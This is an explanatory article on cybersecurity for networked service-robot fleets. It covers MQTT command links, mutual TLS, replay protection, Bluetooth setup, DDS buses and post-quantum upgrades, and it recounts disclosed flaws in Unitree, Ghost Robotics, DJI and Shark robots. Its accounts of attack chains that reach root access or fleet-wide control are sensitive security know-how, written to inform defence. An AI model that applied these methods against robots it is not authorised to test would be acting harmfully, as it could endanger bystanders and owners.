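# Security of service-robot fleets: command links, maintenance access, intrusion logs and fleet-wide patching

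## How a robot fleet is controlled over a network

Service robots carry meals to restaurant tables, deliver takeaways along pavements, vacuum floors, clear yards and patrol sites. Most steer themselves, but they depend on a network for orders, maps and software, and often for help from a person when they get stuck. A fleet is all the robots of one maker or operator that are controlled through the same servers. Technology analyst Dan Ives estimates that the United States has roughly 5,000 delivery robots, according to The Business Times' *This robot will deliver your food, if it doesn’t get smashed first* (2026). Home robots are far more numerous. A researcher who watched one region of the cloud service behind Shark's vacuums saw more than 1.5 million serial numbers in 24 hours, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026).

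A break-in at one robot is a nuisance for its owner, but it becomes a problem for everyone else if the intruder can get from there to the servers or other robots. Whether that is possible depends on the route commands take and who can insert commands along it.

### From the app to the wheels

Bear Robotics' *Mission*, a reference page for programmers who work with the company's restaurant robots, lists the contents of an order to take plates to a table: the robot's identifier, the kind of job (delivery) and the name of the destination, which should match a label on the robot's map. A waiter can start the same job from the robot's touchscreen. The robot's status reports include an "owner" field, which shows whether an order came from the touchscreen or from outside software.

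The app sends the order over the internet to the maker's servers. Before passing it on, the server has to check who sent it and whether that account may command that robot. Bear's servers reject a preset job if the account does not own the robot or the robot is already busy, and they return an error if the robot does not confirm in time. The ownership check is the easiest of these to leave out, because every legitimate order still works without it.

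The order must now reach one robot out of thousands, and that robot probably sits behind a restaurant router that blocks incoming connections. Many makers solve this by having each robot open a connection to a server called a message broker and keep it open. The usual protocol is MQTT, in which each robot subscribes to named channels, called topics, and the broker forwards the messages sent to them. VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026), a format that the German car industry's association publishes for transport robots, follows the usual pattern. It suggests topic names made up of the interface, its version, the manufacturer, the robot's serial number and the type of message, so robot 0001 receives its orders on a topic that ends in "0001/order". The robot reports its state on a similarly named topic. Anyone with permission to publish on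 the order topic can therefore send that robot somewhere, and anyone who can guess other robots' serial numbers can guess their topics.

VDA puts cybersecurity outside the scope of the format and leaves protection of the traffic to whoever configures the broker. A fleet can therefore follow the format and still accept orders from unauthorized senders. If a robot that follows VDA's rules loses its connection to the broker, it keeps its order and continues to the last point that the fleet's control system has released, so cutting the connection may not stop it immediately.

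The order arrives at the robot's main computer, typically a small Linux machine. The computer finds table 12 on its stored map, plans a path and uses the robot's sensors to check for chairs and children. Many times a second, it sends a target speed to the motor controller, a separate circuit that feeds current to the wheels. At the table, the robot waits until a set time has passed or someone lifts the plates. Its trays detect the change in weight, to within 10 grams on the tray-carrying model, according to Bear Robotics' *Servi*.

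The motor controller normally cannot tell where a target speed came from. An intruder who controls the main computer can ignore the login, the ownership check and the broker, because they all lie upstream. Some robots have a bumper or emergency-stop button that cuts power to the motors whatever the software does, which may still protect bystanders.

### Encryption, authentication, authorization and root access

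Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. On the command link, the path by which instructions reach a robot, encryption stops other people on the restaurant's Wi-Fi from reading the instructions or altering them unnoticed. The link also needs authentication, which verifies the sender, because an impostor can send encrypted instructions too.

Authentication means proving who is at the other end of a connection. People usually authenticate to a fleet's servers with a password, while robots often use a client certificate, which is a signed file paired with a secret key in the robot's memory. Passwords, tokens, keys and certificates are all credentials.

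Authorization determines what an authenticated party may do, and to which robot. Each of Shark's vacuums carried a certificate to identify itself, but the permissions attached to it were so broad that one vacuum's certificate could be used to command others in the same cloud region.

Someone with root access to a robot has full control of its operating system, like an administrator on a family computer who can install or delete anything, read everyone's files and lock other users out. That control extends to the robot's cameras, microphones, stored Wi-Fi password and any logs that might have recorded a break-in.

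### The other ways in

Our waiter's order went through the app and the maker's servers. A typical fleet has at least six other access routes, and a different group of people holds the credentials for each.

| Way in | Ordinary use | Who holds the credential |
|---|---|---|
| Short-range radio, usually Bluetooth | Giving a new robot its Wi-Fi details | The owner, through a phone; in weak designs nobody needs one |
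| Local network | Direct control from a tablet or handheld controller on site | Site staff, often by way of one password that all of them know |
| Fleet-management website | Scheduling, watching and steering many robots | The operator's supervisors and the maker's administrators |
| Remote support tunnel, a connection the robot opens to the maker's server | Letting engineers log in from outside | The maker's support staff |
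| Maintenance ports such as USB, Ethernet or a debug connector | Repair and factory set-up | Technicians; in weak designs, whoever opens the case |
| Update server | Sending new software to every robot | The maker's release staff, who also hold the key that marks an update as genuine |

The radio link used for setup is a common weak point because a robot must accept instructions before it is linked to an owner. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) describes two routes to root access on a humanoid from the Chinese maker Unitree, one of which starts over Bluetooth. Olivier Laflamme, the researcher behind the Bluetooth route, found that the robot accepted setup messages from anyone in range. A Unitree cloud service also gave a robot's secret key to any logged-in account without checking who owned the machine. Laflamme says the attack can spread from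 one G1 to the next, though the only trial involved two robots in one room. Unitree added the missing ownership check in July 2026 and released new firmware on 1 September, but Laflamme has not tested whether that firmware fixes the other flaws. Home robots have had the same kind of fault. An advisory in GCVE, a public index of known flaws, says an attacker within Bluetooth range, or with suitable network access, could completely take over ECOVACS mowers and vacuums.

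Makers have tended to rely on a site's Wi-Fi to control who can reach their robots over the local network. Anyone who joined the internal Wi-Fi of Ghost Robotics' Vision 60, a four-legged robot for armed forces and security teams, could open its administration page without a login, watch its cameras and steer it. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity agency, published the flaw along with two others and knew of no fix for any of them.

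Access to the fleet-management website gives more control than access to any single robot. Boston Dynamics' *About Orbit (formerly Scout)* describes one such system, which can run on site or in the cloud and stores data from every mission and remote-driving session of a fleet of Spot robots. Bear Robotics' programming interface covers missions, maps and operating-system-level commands. In 2022 the security company Cynerio disclosed five flaws in the server that controls Aethon's TUG robots, which carry medicines and linen in hospitals. The worst flaw let an attacker take control of the robots without a password. Aethon issued fixes.

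Support tunnels are harder for an operator to see, because the robot opens them from the inside and ordinary firewalls allow outgoing connections. An entry on Yarbo's yard robot in the Vulners database, for instance, records a hidden backdoor that may have allowed unauthorized remote access. An update server can be dangerous even without a flaw, because it can replace the software on every robot. An intruder who controlled both the server and the signing key would have root access to the fleet.

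### How one robot can open the rest

The cheapest way to build a large robot fleet is to load identical software, including a shared credential, onto every robot. Someone who buys or steals one robot can then open it and read the credential from its memory. The servers cannot distinguish a person using that credential from a robot in the fleet, and the other robots may accept it too. Engineers call this a fleet-wide compromise, meaning that a fault or secret found in one robot gives an attacker control of many or all of them.

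GCVE's *CVE-2020-10270* concerns transport robots from the Danish maker MiR. Their wireless interfaces all came with the same well-known usernames and passwords, which the manufacturer had printed in its user guides.

Shared secrets are also hard to replace once stolen. The normal response to a stolen credential is to revoke it so that it stops working everywhere, but revoking a secret that ten thousand robots share cuts them all off. The maker first has to get a replacement to each robot, over a link that the thief can also use.

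Giving each robot its own credential solves this problem, but one credential can still expose other robots if the servers don't limit what it can reach. Shark's machines had their own certificates, yet the researcher needed only one because the servers did not restrict its access. Similarly, the owner of a DJI vacuum used its credential to reach thousands of other people's machines.

### What sets robots apart from other connected devices

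Printers, doorbells and routers have had faults of all these kinds for years, and many of the same fixes work for robots. But robots move, so the consequences are different when those fixes fail. A researcher at the security company IOActive (2026) notes that a flaw in a robot can hurt the person standing next to it, whereas a flaw in a web application leaks data. By 2017, IOActive had found nearly 50 vulnerabilities in robots from several makers.

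Recorded Future (2026), a threat-intelligence company, notes that robots combine cameras, microphones, radios, a cloud connection and moving parts in one machine. A burglar would value a robot vacuum's stored map of a home, and an intruder who only wants to look has no reason to make the robot behave oddly.

The Business Times reports that people in American cities kicked, tipped over and filmed delivery robots throughout 2026. When a robot is left on its side in public at night, anyone can reach its maintenance ports. An intrusion may also be hard to recognise from a robot's behaviour. Delivery robots have blocked ambulances, fallen down stairs and driven into an active fire zone with no attacker involved, so an operator who sees one act strangely will reasonably suspect a software fault first.

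Finally, robots stay in service for years, often after their makers have lost interest in the model. From December 2027, PYMNTS reports, a new law will require makers of connected products on the EU market to provide free security updates for a support period of generally at least five years.

### What the known flaws show

On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group with links to the DEF CON hacker conference, opened a database of published weaknesses in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. According to CTFtime's *robotichackingcommunity*, the organisers come from a laboratory at VicOne, a company that sells robot security. The group's first analysis, the best available count, runs to 16 November and covers 1,134 assessed records. An attacker could exploit 897 of them (79.1%) over a network or from nearby, for example by Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. Only 8 required someone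 to touch the hardware.

Only 255 of the records concern robots proper, so the 79.1% describes a mixed population. The robot records look worse on a stricter test, as 167 of them (65.5%) describe flaws that an attacker could exploit over a network with no login and no action by the user. The group found confirmed evidence of a fix for 127 (49.8%), compared with 90% for AI software. It judged that 81 could seriously affect physical safety, but stressed that this was its own assessment and not a count of attacks.

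The lack of a confirmed fix does not prove that a flaw is still open. SharkNinja fixed its permissions on the server, so owners had nothing to install, and if a maker does the same without announcing it, a database may have no record of the fix. But makers do also neglect reports. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* describes how two researchers reported a flaw to Unitree in May 2025, heard nothing more after July and went public. A year later Laflamme praised Unitree for its quick response.

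The figure of 8 can mislead readers about maintenance ports. In the Shark attack, the researcher extracted a certificate from a vacuum and then sent commands over the internet, so a single label for the type of access cannot cover both steps. Researchers also publish what they look for, and faults that require opening a robot get less attention than faults that can be exploited from a distance.

Above all, the database cannot show how often attacks happen or how many robots still run the faulty software. The maker with the most recorded flaws may not be the one attacked most. In TechRadar's *We need to stop confusing compliance with security*, the security firm Securin compares flaw counts with attacks for water-supply equipment. Advantech had the most critical vulnerabilities, yet none appeared in the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws. Unitronics had two relevant advisories, but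 attackers took over at least 75 of its controllers within about three months, using default or missing passwords. No comparable record of attacks on robots exists yet. VicOne has tracked a little over 20 public cases in 18 months, but that total includes researchers' disclosures as well as real incidents.

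## Encrypting the command link

A command to a restaurant robot crosses networks that neither the maker nor the operator controls, such as the landlord's Wi-Fi and an internet provider's equipment. TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol that protects web pages, is the usual way to encrypt and authenticate this traffic, and most message brokers support it. Normally only the browser checks the website's identity, but a robot fleet needs mutual TLS, in which the robot and the server check each other's.

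### Setting up the connection

At the factory, each robot generates a secret key that stays inside the machine and a matching public key that anyone may see. The maker's certificate authority, a closely guarded system that signs certificates, then signs the client certificate, which ties the public key to the robot's serial number. The factory also stores the authority's certificate in the robot so that the robot can recognise genuine servers.

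In service, the robot contacts the broker and the two computers run an exchange called a handshake. In TLS 1.3, the current version, it goes as follows:

1. The robot sends a list of the encryption methods it supports, along with a temporary public key that it has just generated.
2. The broker chooses a method and replies with a temporary public key of its own. Both computers can now calculate the same shared secret, and they encrypt everything after this point.
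3. The broker sends its certificate and a signature over the exchange so far. The robot checks that the maker's authority signed the certificate, that the certificate is in date and that it names the server the robot meant to reach. The signature shows that the broker holds the matching secret key, so an impostor gains nothing by copying the certificate.
4. The robot sends its own certificate and signature. The broker makes the same checks and also looks up whether the maker has revoked the certificate.
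5. Each side sends a checksum of the exchange, calculated with the shared secret. If someone on the route altered an early message, for instance to strip the strong methods from the robot's list, the checksums disagree and the connection fails.

The robot and the broker create the shared secret by Diffie–Hellman key agreement. The robot picks a random number *a* and sends g^a, where g is a public value; the broker picks *b* and sends g^b. The robot raises g^b to the power *a*, the broker raises g^a to the power *b*, and both get g^(ab). The calculations use an elliptic curve, a mathematical structure in which no published method lets an ordinary computer work back from g^a to *a* in a practical amount of time. Both sides delete *a* and *b* after the session, so someone who later steals the robot and reads its secret key cannot decrypt old recordings of its traffic, though they can pose as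 that robot.

From then on, every message carries a tag that only a holder of the session keys can calculate, and both sides count the messages. If a message is changed, missing or repeated, the tag check fails and the receiver closes the connection.

Developers often disable certificate checks while they work with test servers, and the setting can remain in the finished product. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, examined Unitree's G1 humanoid and found that it used TLS 1.3 to reach Unitree's brokers, and that the broker they tried refused anonymous logins. But the component that handles live video and remote control over WebRTC, a standard for direct connections between devices, shipped with certificate checks turned off. So did the connection for the robot's voice assistant. An attacker on the network path could pose as the server on either link and read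 the traffic despite the encryption.

A robot that does not check its server's certificate still connects and works normally, so daily use does not reveal the fault. An operator can find it by pointing the robot at a test server whose certificate comes from the wrong authority and seeing whether it connects.

Correct certificate checks can stop legitimate robots from connecting. A robot without a battery-backed clock may start up with its date set to 1970 and reject every certificate as not yet valid, which tempts makers to skip the date check. A robot stored in a warehouse may find that its certificate has expired and be unable to log in to fetch a new one. Many makers therefore install a long-lived factory certificate that a robot can use only to request short-lived working ones.

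### Replayed, late and competing commands

TLS protects one connection at a time, but a waiter's command to a robot passes through at least two, with the manufacturer's servers in between. Those servers decrypt the command and encrypt it again. An intruder on the servers could store a command and resend it the next day over a valid connection.

A broker can also deliver old commands without an attacker. In MQTT's "at least once" mode, the broker resends a message if it receives no acknowledgment. It can also queue messages for an offline robot, and store the last message on a topic to send to each new subscriber. Repeating a delivery to a table is a nuisance, but a command to drive forward that arrives ten minutes late could hurt someone.

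The remedy is to protect the command itself as well as the connection. The sender adds the robot's serial number, a counter, the time of issue and an expiry time, then signs the whole message. The robot rejects any command that carries another serial number, repeats an old counter value or has expired. The robot must store the counter through restarts, or switching it off and on would make old commands valid again. Some designs instead have the robot issue a new random session number at each start, which every command must include.

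Expiry times depend on the robot's clock. Robots often set their clocks from the network without checking who supplied the time, and an attacker who can turn a clock back can make expired commands valid again. The counter still rejects commands the robot has already obeyed, so fleets should use it alongside expiry times. Fleets should also keep movement commands out of TLS 1.3's "early data" option, which makes reconnecting slightly faster but lets an attacker replay any data the robot or server accepts that way.

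How long a command should stay valid depends on its type. A delivery job can reasonably stay valid for several minutes. A person driving a robot by joystick sends a stream of small speed commands, which should each expire within a fraction of a second. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second that waits half a second for the next command travels 75 centimetres before it begins to brake.

Two people can send valid commands that conflict. A common design gives one session at a time a lease, a temporary right to control the robot that the holder must keep renewing. The robot rejects movement commands from everyone else. Another supervisor can take over only through a deliberate step that alerts the current holder. Any authorized person should still be able to stop the robot without waiting for a lease.

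### When the link drops

Robots lose their connection in lifts, basements and crowded streets. The maker has to decide beforehand what a robot does when this happens. That behaviour must also be safe when an attacker causes the loss, because anyone with a radio jammer can do so.

A remotely driven robot should stop when it loses its command link, because nobody is steering it. A robot that steers itself has more options. On a factory floor, it can reasonably continue to the last released point, as VDA's format prescribes. A delivery robot halfway across a road should finish crossing and then wait where it blocks nobody. Sending a patrol robot home would let anyone with a jammer end the patrol.

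The broker detects a lost connection too slowly to trigger any of this. An MQTT client must send something within a set interval, and the broker waits one and a half times that long before treating the client as lost, so with a 60-second interval, detection may take 90 seconds. Robots that people drive remotely need a separate, much faster heartbeat signal, which the robot itself must monitor.

A robot that loses its connection should never fall back to a less secure one. Some connected devices reopen their setup Wi-Fi when they cannot reach the internet, so an attacker can jam the protected link and then attack the weaker setup network. When the link returns, the robot should run a full handshake, discard any queued movement commands and wait for someone to take control again.

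### Links that bypass the internet

TLS to the maker's servers does not protect commands that a phone sends to the robot over Bluetooth. Bluetooth Low Energy, the version that robots commonly use for setup, has its own encryption, which two devices set up when they pair. In the pairing mode called Just Works, nobody compares or enters a code, so the link is encrypted but the robot cannot distinguish the owner's phone from a stranger's. A fixed six-digit code is only a little better, because an attacker can recover it through repeated attempts. A long random key, different for each robot and printed as a QR code inside the case, is much stronger. The maker can also add a button, so that the robot accepts setup messages only for a few minutes after someone presses it.

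Some robots also create their own Wi-Fi network, including the G1, which *Hacking Unitree G1 humanoid robots* (Laskov, 2026) describes as a router as well as a robot. A Wi-Fi password keeps outsiders off the network but doesn't identify individual users, so the robot's controls need their own login and TLS. The phone app can store the robot's public key at setup and refuse to connect if the key later changes.

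Hand controllers often use a separate radio, and makers may assume that nobody else will learn its protocol. Each controller should share a key with one robot, and each radio packet should carry a counter so that an attacker cannot record a "forward" command and replay it. *Skynet Starter Kit*, a talk by Qu, Xu and Xiao for the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, describes flaws they exploited in Unitree's links over Bluetooth, WebRTC and LoRa, a low-power radio with a much longer range than Bluetooth.

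Inside the robot, the programs that read cameras, plan paths and command motors also exchange messages. Many robots use DDS (Data Distribution Service) for this. Programs using DDS announce themselves on the network and then connect to each other directly, without a central broker. ROS 2, a widely used open-source toolkit for building robots, runs on DDS by default. Unless the builder turns on a security extension, DDS does not encrypt messages or check who sent them.

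That may be acceptable on a cable sealed inside the body, but it becomes dangerous when the same network extends to an Ethernet socket or the robot's Wi-Fi. On the G1, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that someone on the local network could collect sound, video and laser-scanner data just by listening. Writing to the bus can be worse. *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) reports that one unprotected DDS channel on Unitree's four-legged Go2 let an attacker on the network run code with root access. A later firmware version hid the channel on ordinary models but not on the EDU version for researchers and schools. Unitree will probably leave it open there to suit that model's buyers, so an operator with EDU robots has to isolate the network.

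Even a perfectly secure command link would not have protected against Laflamme's other Go2 flaw. The robot ran small programs that the owner's phone app supplied, and someone could alter them in the phone's storage before the app sent them. Unitree released a patch in February 2026.

The DDS security extension, which ROS 2 supports through a set of tools called SROS2, gives programs certificates and a signed list of the topics they may read or write. It can encrypt a topic or, to save processing time on camera streams, only protect it against tampering. Each pair of programs must authenticate each other, and the number of pairs grows quickly as programs are added. The G1's main control program supervises 26 others. If each of those joined DDS separately, the robot would have to authenticate 325 pairs at startup.

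The extension most often fails because of a permissive setting that lets ROS 2 start a program without protection if its key files are missing. An engineer can check for this by connecting a laptop with an ordinary ROS 2 installation to the robot's network. If the laptop lists the robot's topics, the bus is open. The extension cannot stop an intruder with root access, who can read the keys.

### Unitree's two Bluetooth failures

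Unitree's robots encrypted their setup messages, but strangers could still get in through a flaw called UniPwn, which Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published on 20 September 2025. It affected two of the company's four-legged robots and two of its humanoids. IEEE Spectrum reports that every robot used the same built-in keys and that Makris had posted them on X in July. Once the keys were public, the encryption no longer protected the robots, however long the keys were.

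The robot effectively accepted anyone who held the key. It then passed the Wi-Fi details it received to its operating system without checking them for hidden commands, which gave the sender root access. Four models shared the fault because their firmware comes from a common code base, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025). The severity score of 7.3 out of 10 assumes that the attacker has already authenticated. AHA!'s *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), the notice from the security group that published this part of the flaw, calls that assumption somewhat misleading because a companion flaw made the login trivial to bypass.

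Unitree's account of the repair also conflicts with the test results. According to AHA!, the company told the researchers in July 2025 that a fix might take years. On 29 September it announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. On 7 October AHA! confirmed that recent updates did not fix the flaw. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the robot-security company Alias Robotics, advised owners to turn off Bluetooth and keep the robots on an isolated Wi-Fi network until a fix arrived.

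He and his co-authors nevertheless rated the G1's security design as the most mature they had seen in a commercial robot. Their comparison table lists it as having no hardcoded secrets, although the same paper describes hardcoded keys that every unit shares. Unitree's update files have a similar weakness, because attackers can obtain the key material that protects them, according to *CVE-2026-1442* in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD).

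By August 2026, when Olivier Laflamme published the Bluetooth attack he calls UniBLEed, each G1 EDU had its own key. The robot would give any nearby device an encrypted package containing that key, and only Unitree's servers could decrypt the package. This improved on the design that UniPwn exploited, but it relied on Unitree's cloud service to check ownership, which the service did not do.

INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) records that an attacker needed neither pairing nor credentials. More exactly, they needed nothing specific to the victim's robot, since a free Unitree account was enough to obtain the key. According to Paganini's *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (2026), the same key protected both the Bluetooth channel and the setup of WebRTC connections. With separate keys, a leak of one would not have opened the other link. The attacker could then gain root access through a memory fault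 in the robot's setup code.

UniBLEed's companion flaw could be exploited without Bluetooth. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026), the G1's bridge between WebRTC and its internal DDS bus required no login, so anyone on the robot's local network could send messages to the programs inside.

Xakep's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026) reports that Laflamme reproduced the flaws on four robots but tried spreading the attack only between two. An uncontrolled outbreak remains possible in principle, but nobody has shown one.

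Unitree's July 2026 server fix blocked Laflamme's method. An attacker now needs an account linked to the target robot or a copy of its key, The Hacker News reports. Anyone who collected keys before July may still be able to use them unless Unitree has replaced them. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that the September firmware, version 1.5.5.0, blocks the rest of the attack chain, but neither Laflamme nor any other researcher appears to have tested it. A careful operator would install the update and keep Bluetooth off where possible.

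### Joining or seizing another operator's session

Ghost Robotics' Vision 60 lacked most of the protections described above. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026), published on 27 July, covers three flaws in version 5.5.0 of the controller app. CVE-2026-12989, the missing login on the administration page, also exposes the emergency stop. CVE-2026-12990 lets someone with a modified app join a session in progress, watch the video and send some commands without the legitimate operator noticing. A properly enforced lease would have blocked those commands, but keeping the video private would also have required a login.

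CVE-2026-12991 exists because messages have no cryptographic protection. An attacker on the local network can place a computer between the operator and the robot, disconnect the operator and block every attempt to regain control. Mutual TLS would prevent the attacker from forging commands, but not from cutting the connection. The outcome would then depend on how the robot behaves when it loses the link.

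In December, Modern Robotics & A.I. found that the advisory still listed no fix. Ghost Robotics may have given one directly to its customers, so owners should ask the company. They should also ask about the mobile network link, since operators can connect to the robot over 4G as well as Wi-Fi, according to ICS-CSIRT's *CVE-2025-41108* (2025), the record of an earlier Vision 60 flaw with a severity score of 9.8.

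*Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* (Qiao, 2025) describes how researchers at Darknavy, a security company in Singapore and Shanghai, took over a Unitree humanoid in front of a reporter. After about a minute, the light on the robot's head turned from blue to red and it stopped responding to its controller. Darknavy's Qu Shipei then commanded it to rush at the reporter, swinging its fist. The company's Xiao Xuangan said a team had also taken over a four-legged Lite robot from another Chinese maker, Deep Robotics, in an hour.

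Xiao described first gaining remote control, then bypassing the official controller to drive the motors directly. Encryption can block only the first stage. The demonstration was also prepared in advance by experts, so it is weak evidence of how quickly a stranger could do the same. In a talk written with Xu Zikai, Qu and Xiao also describe a cloud flaw that let them take over any G1 connected to the internet. It is unclear whether Unitree's July 2026 fix removed that flaw.

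### Comparing the options

Encryption itself costs little and adds little delay. Once a connection is open, TLS 1.3 adds 22 bytes to each record, and a modern processor encrypts a short command in microseconds. The handshake adds one round trip to the server, perhaps 80 milliseconds on a mobile network, and happens only when the robot connects. It costs more to issue certificates in the factory, renew them for years and keep the certificate authority's secret key safe.

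| Option | Main cost | Added delay | Who can still get in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wi-Fi password only | Almost none | Negligible | Anyone who has the password |
| TLS with a server certificate; robot logs in with a token | Managing tokens | One round trip per connection | Anyone who copies a token |
| Mutual TLS | Certificate authority, factory step, renewals | About the same | An intruder at the broker, or one who has taken over a robot |
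| Mutual TLS plus signed, numbered, expiring commands | Software at both ends, a key for each sender | Usually a few milliseconds or less | Anyone who steals a sender's key |
| Bluetooth setup with a separate key for each robot | Label and factory record | A few seconds, once | Anyone who can read the label |
| DDS security extension | Certificates and permission files, processing power | Slower startup, some load on video | An intruder with root access |

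For a fleet on the public internet, mutual TLS with expiring commands is a sensible minimum. The extra signature matters most where several companies share a broker or where people drive the robots remotely. On the internal bus, keeping DDS on a network that can't be reached through any socket or radio is often cheaper than using the DDS security extension. The extension is worth its cost where that separation is impossible, as on robots that customers program themselves.

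### Replaceable cryptography for ten-year robots

A robot sold in December 2026 and built to last ten years will still be working in late 2036. Its TLS connection will probably depend on elliptic-curve cryptography or RSA, an older public-key method. A large enough quantum computer could break both. No such computer exists yet, but an eavesdropper can record traffic now and decrypt it later if one is built. For a patrol robot, that traffic includes video and maps of the buildings it guards.

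The replacements are called post-quantum algorithms. Two of the main ones, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, are based on mathematical problems about lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on such problems, found by an internal version of its Claude model. A panel of 21 independent cryptographers concluded that the attack falls far short of breaking either standard, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, a panel member, says in ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* that even 2^1000 quantum operations would not be enough. The older RSA-2048 faces attacks that need far fewer quantum resources, and a paper of 23 November described how to reduce the resources one of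 them needs, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* reports.

On 2 December, US agencies warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect some cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, and they did not name the affected systems, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026). A robot maker therefore cannot tell whether its own algorithms are affected, which is a strong reason to make all of them replaceable.

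Key agreement should change first, because a future quantum computer could decrypt traffic recorded today. TLS can already combine an elliptic curve with ML-KEM, so that an eavesdropper would have to break both. With ML-KEM's middle setting, the public key that the robot sends grows from 32 bytes to 1,216. Certificates and their signatures should change next. Forging them would require a working quantum computer, so old recordings do not add to the risk, but every server and robot must understand the new format before the maker can switch. An ML-DSA signature at the middle setting takes 3,309 bytes, compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve signature. A robot that sends two certificates and a signature would need about 14 kilobytes for the keys and signatures alone. That hardly matters on Wi-Fi but could strain a small Bluetooth chip. The cipher that encrypts the messages needs at most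 a longer key.

A robot's startup check on its own software is the hardest part to replace, because makers often build the key and algorithm into a chip. The US National Security Agency (NSA) told owners of national security systems to prioritize firmware signatures and hardware of this kind, since changing them after purchase may be difficult or impossible. It also wants spare memory and processing power for future algorithms, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. One candidate for the startup check is SLH-DSA, a signature method based on hash functions instead of lattices. Anthropic's attack does not affect it, as Biometric Update's *Anthropic’s findings leave digital identity’s post-quantum transition on track* notes. SLH-DSA signatures take at least 7,856 bytes, which is tolerable for a check that runs only when the robot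 starts.

NIST, the US standards agency, said on 3 December that it remains confident in its post-quantum standards. It plans to retire the older algorithms faster, starting with critical and high-risk systems, but gave no new dates, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*. Britain's cybersecurity agency, the NCSC, kept its timetable, which calls for a plan by 2028, the highest-priority changes by 1 January 2031 and all changes by 2035. It advised organizations to adopt its post-quantum settings for TLS now and to ask cloud providers about their plans. A robot bought today with a ten-year service life would still be in use after the 2035 deadline, so its buyer should ask for a written commitment that the maker can change the key agreement, the certificates and the startup check.

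Some robots already in service will never receive such an upgrade. The NSA advises owners to isolate and monitor systems they cannot fix immediately, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. A warehouse, for example, could put its old robots on a closed network behind a small gateway computer that makes the modern TLS connection for them. The operator can replace the gateway without touching the robots.

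## Limiting each credential to one robot

TLS does not stop a customer who logs in properly from requesting somebody else's robot. Several makers have built fleets in which the server confirms that a user is genuine and then lets that user reach every robot.

The Chinese drone maker DJI failed to limit each credential to one robot with its first robot vacuum, the Romo. Sammy Azdoufal, who leads AI strategy at a holiday-rental company, wanted to steer his own Romo with a PlayStation controller. He used Claude Code, an AI coding assistant, to work out how DJI's app communicates with its servers, then extracted his vacuum's identifying token and connected. Roughly 7,000 vacuums responded, according to The Verge's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor* (2026). In a live demonstration on 10 February 2026, his laptop took nine minutes to list 6,700 DJI devices in 24 countries and collect more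 than 100,000 of their messages.

DJI replied that the Romo's traffic had always used TLS, which may well be true. Azdoufal told The Verge that TLS "only protects the pipe". DroneXL (2026) traces the fault to the message broker, which had no access controls on individual topics. Any logged-in client could subscribe to a wildcard, a pattern that matches many topics at once. The broker then decrypted every vacuum's messages and sent them over that client's own encrypted connection.

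Azdoufal is not a security professional. Lichtenberg (2026) argues in *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* that AI coding tools make it much easier for people with less technical knowledge to find and exploit flaws like this one. Makers can therefore no longer rely on their private protocols being hard to understand.

### A rule that names one robot

A broker can confine robot 0417 to its own topics only if it can distinguish that robot from the others. Each robot therefore needs its own client certificate containing its serial number, which the factory step for mutual TLS already provides. The broker also needs a rule for that certificate. If the fleet names its topics by serial number, as VDA suggests, the rule can be two lines long, allowing robot 0417 to publish to its own state topic and subscribe to its own order topic. The broker refuses everything else.

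The rule does not let the robot publish orders, even to itself. Orders come from the maker's servers, and the robot only has to receive them. Someone who copies the certificate out of robot 0417 cannot use it to drive any robot through the broker, including 0417.

An operator can write this rule once for 10,000 robots, because common brokers accept a template with a blank for the serial number and fill it in for each connection. Some templates have a flaw that is easy to miss. They take the serial number from the name an MQTT client chooses for itself when it connects, so a thief with robot 0417's certificate could announce "0418" and receive robot 0418's rights. The broker has to take the number from the certificate, or refuse any client whose announced name doesn't match it.

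Wildcard rules tend to get into products because they are convenient. A developer with five test robots grants each one access to every topic, everything works, and the grant ships. Nobody complains about a rule that is too loose, whereas developers notice one that is too strict the same day, when a robot connects but never receives an order.

### One stolen certificate in a fleet of 10,000

Suppose a maker has 10,000 robots online, each with its own certificate, and a thief copies the certificate from robot 0417. The maker uses either a wildcard rule, which lets any certificate use any robot's topics, or a per-robot rule, which limits each certificate to its own robot's topics.

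| What the thief can do | Wildcard rule | Per-robot rule |
|---|---|---|
| Read status reports, maps and other data on the broker | All 10,000 robots | None, apart from orders sent to 0417 |
| Collect serial numbers | Every robot that is online | 0417 only |
| Send orders | Any robot whose serial number the thief has | None |
| Send system commands, if the robots take them from the broker | Any robot | None |
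| Send false status reports | In any robot's name | In 0417's name |
| Knock robots offline | Any robot | 0417 |

Another client can knock a robot offline by connecting with the robot's client name, because an MQTT broker allows only one connection per name and drops the older one.

Reading all this data takes very little equipment. The Romos in Azdoufal's demonstration reported every three seconds. If the 10,000 robots do the same, the broker handles about 3,300 status messages a second, and a listener with a wildcard subscription receives every serial number within about three seconds. At 500 bytes a message, the stream is roughly 13 megabits a second, which a home broadband line can carry. Sending one 200-byte order to each robot takes two megabytes, about the size of a photograph.

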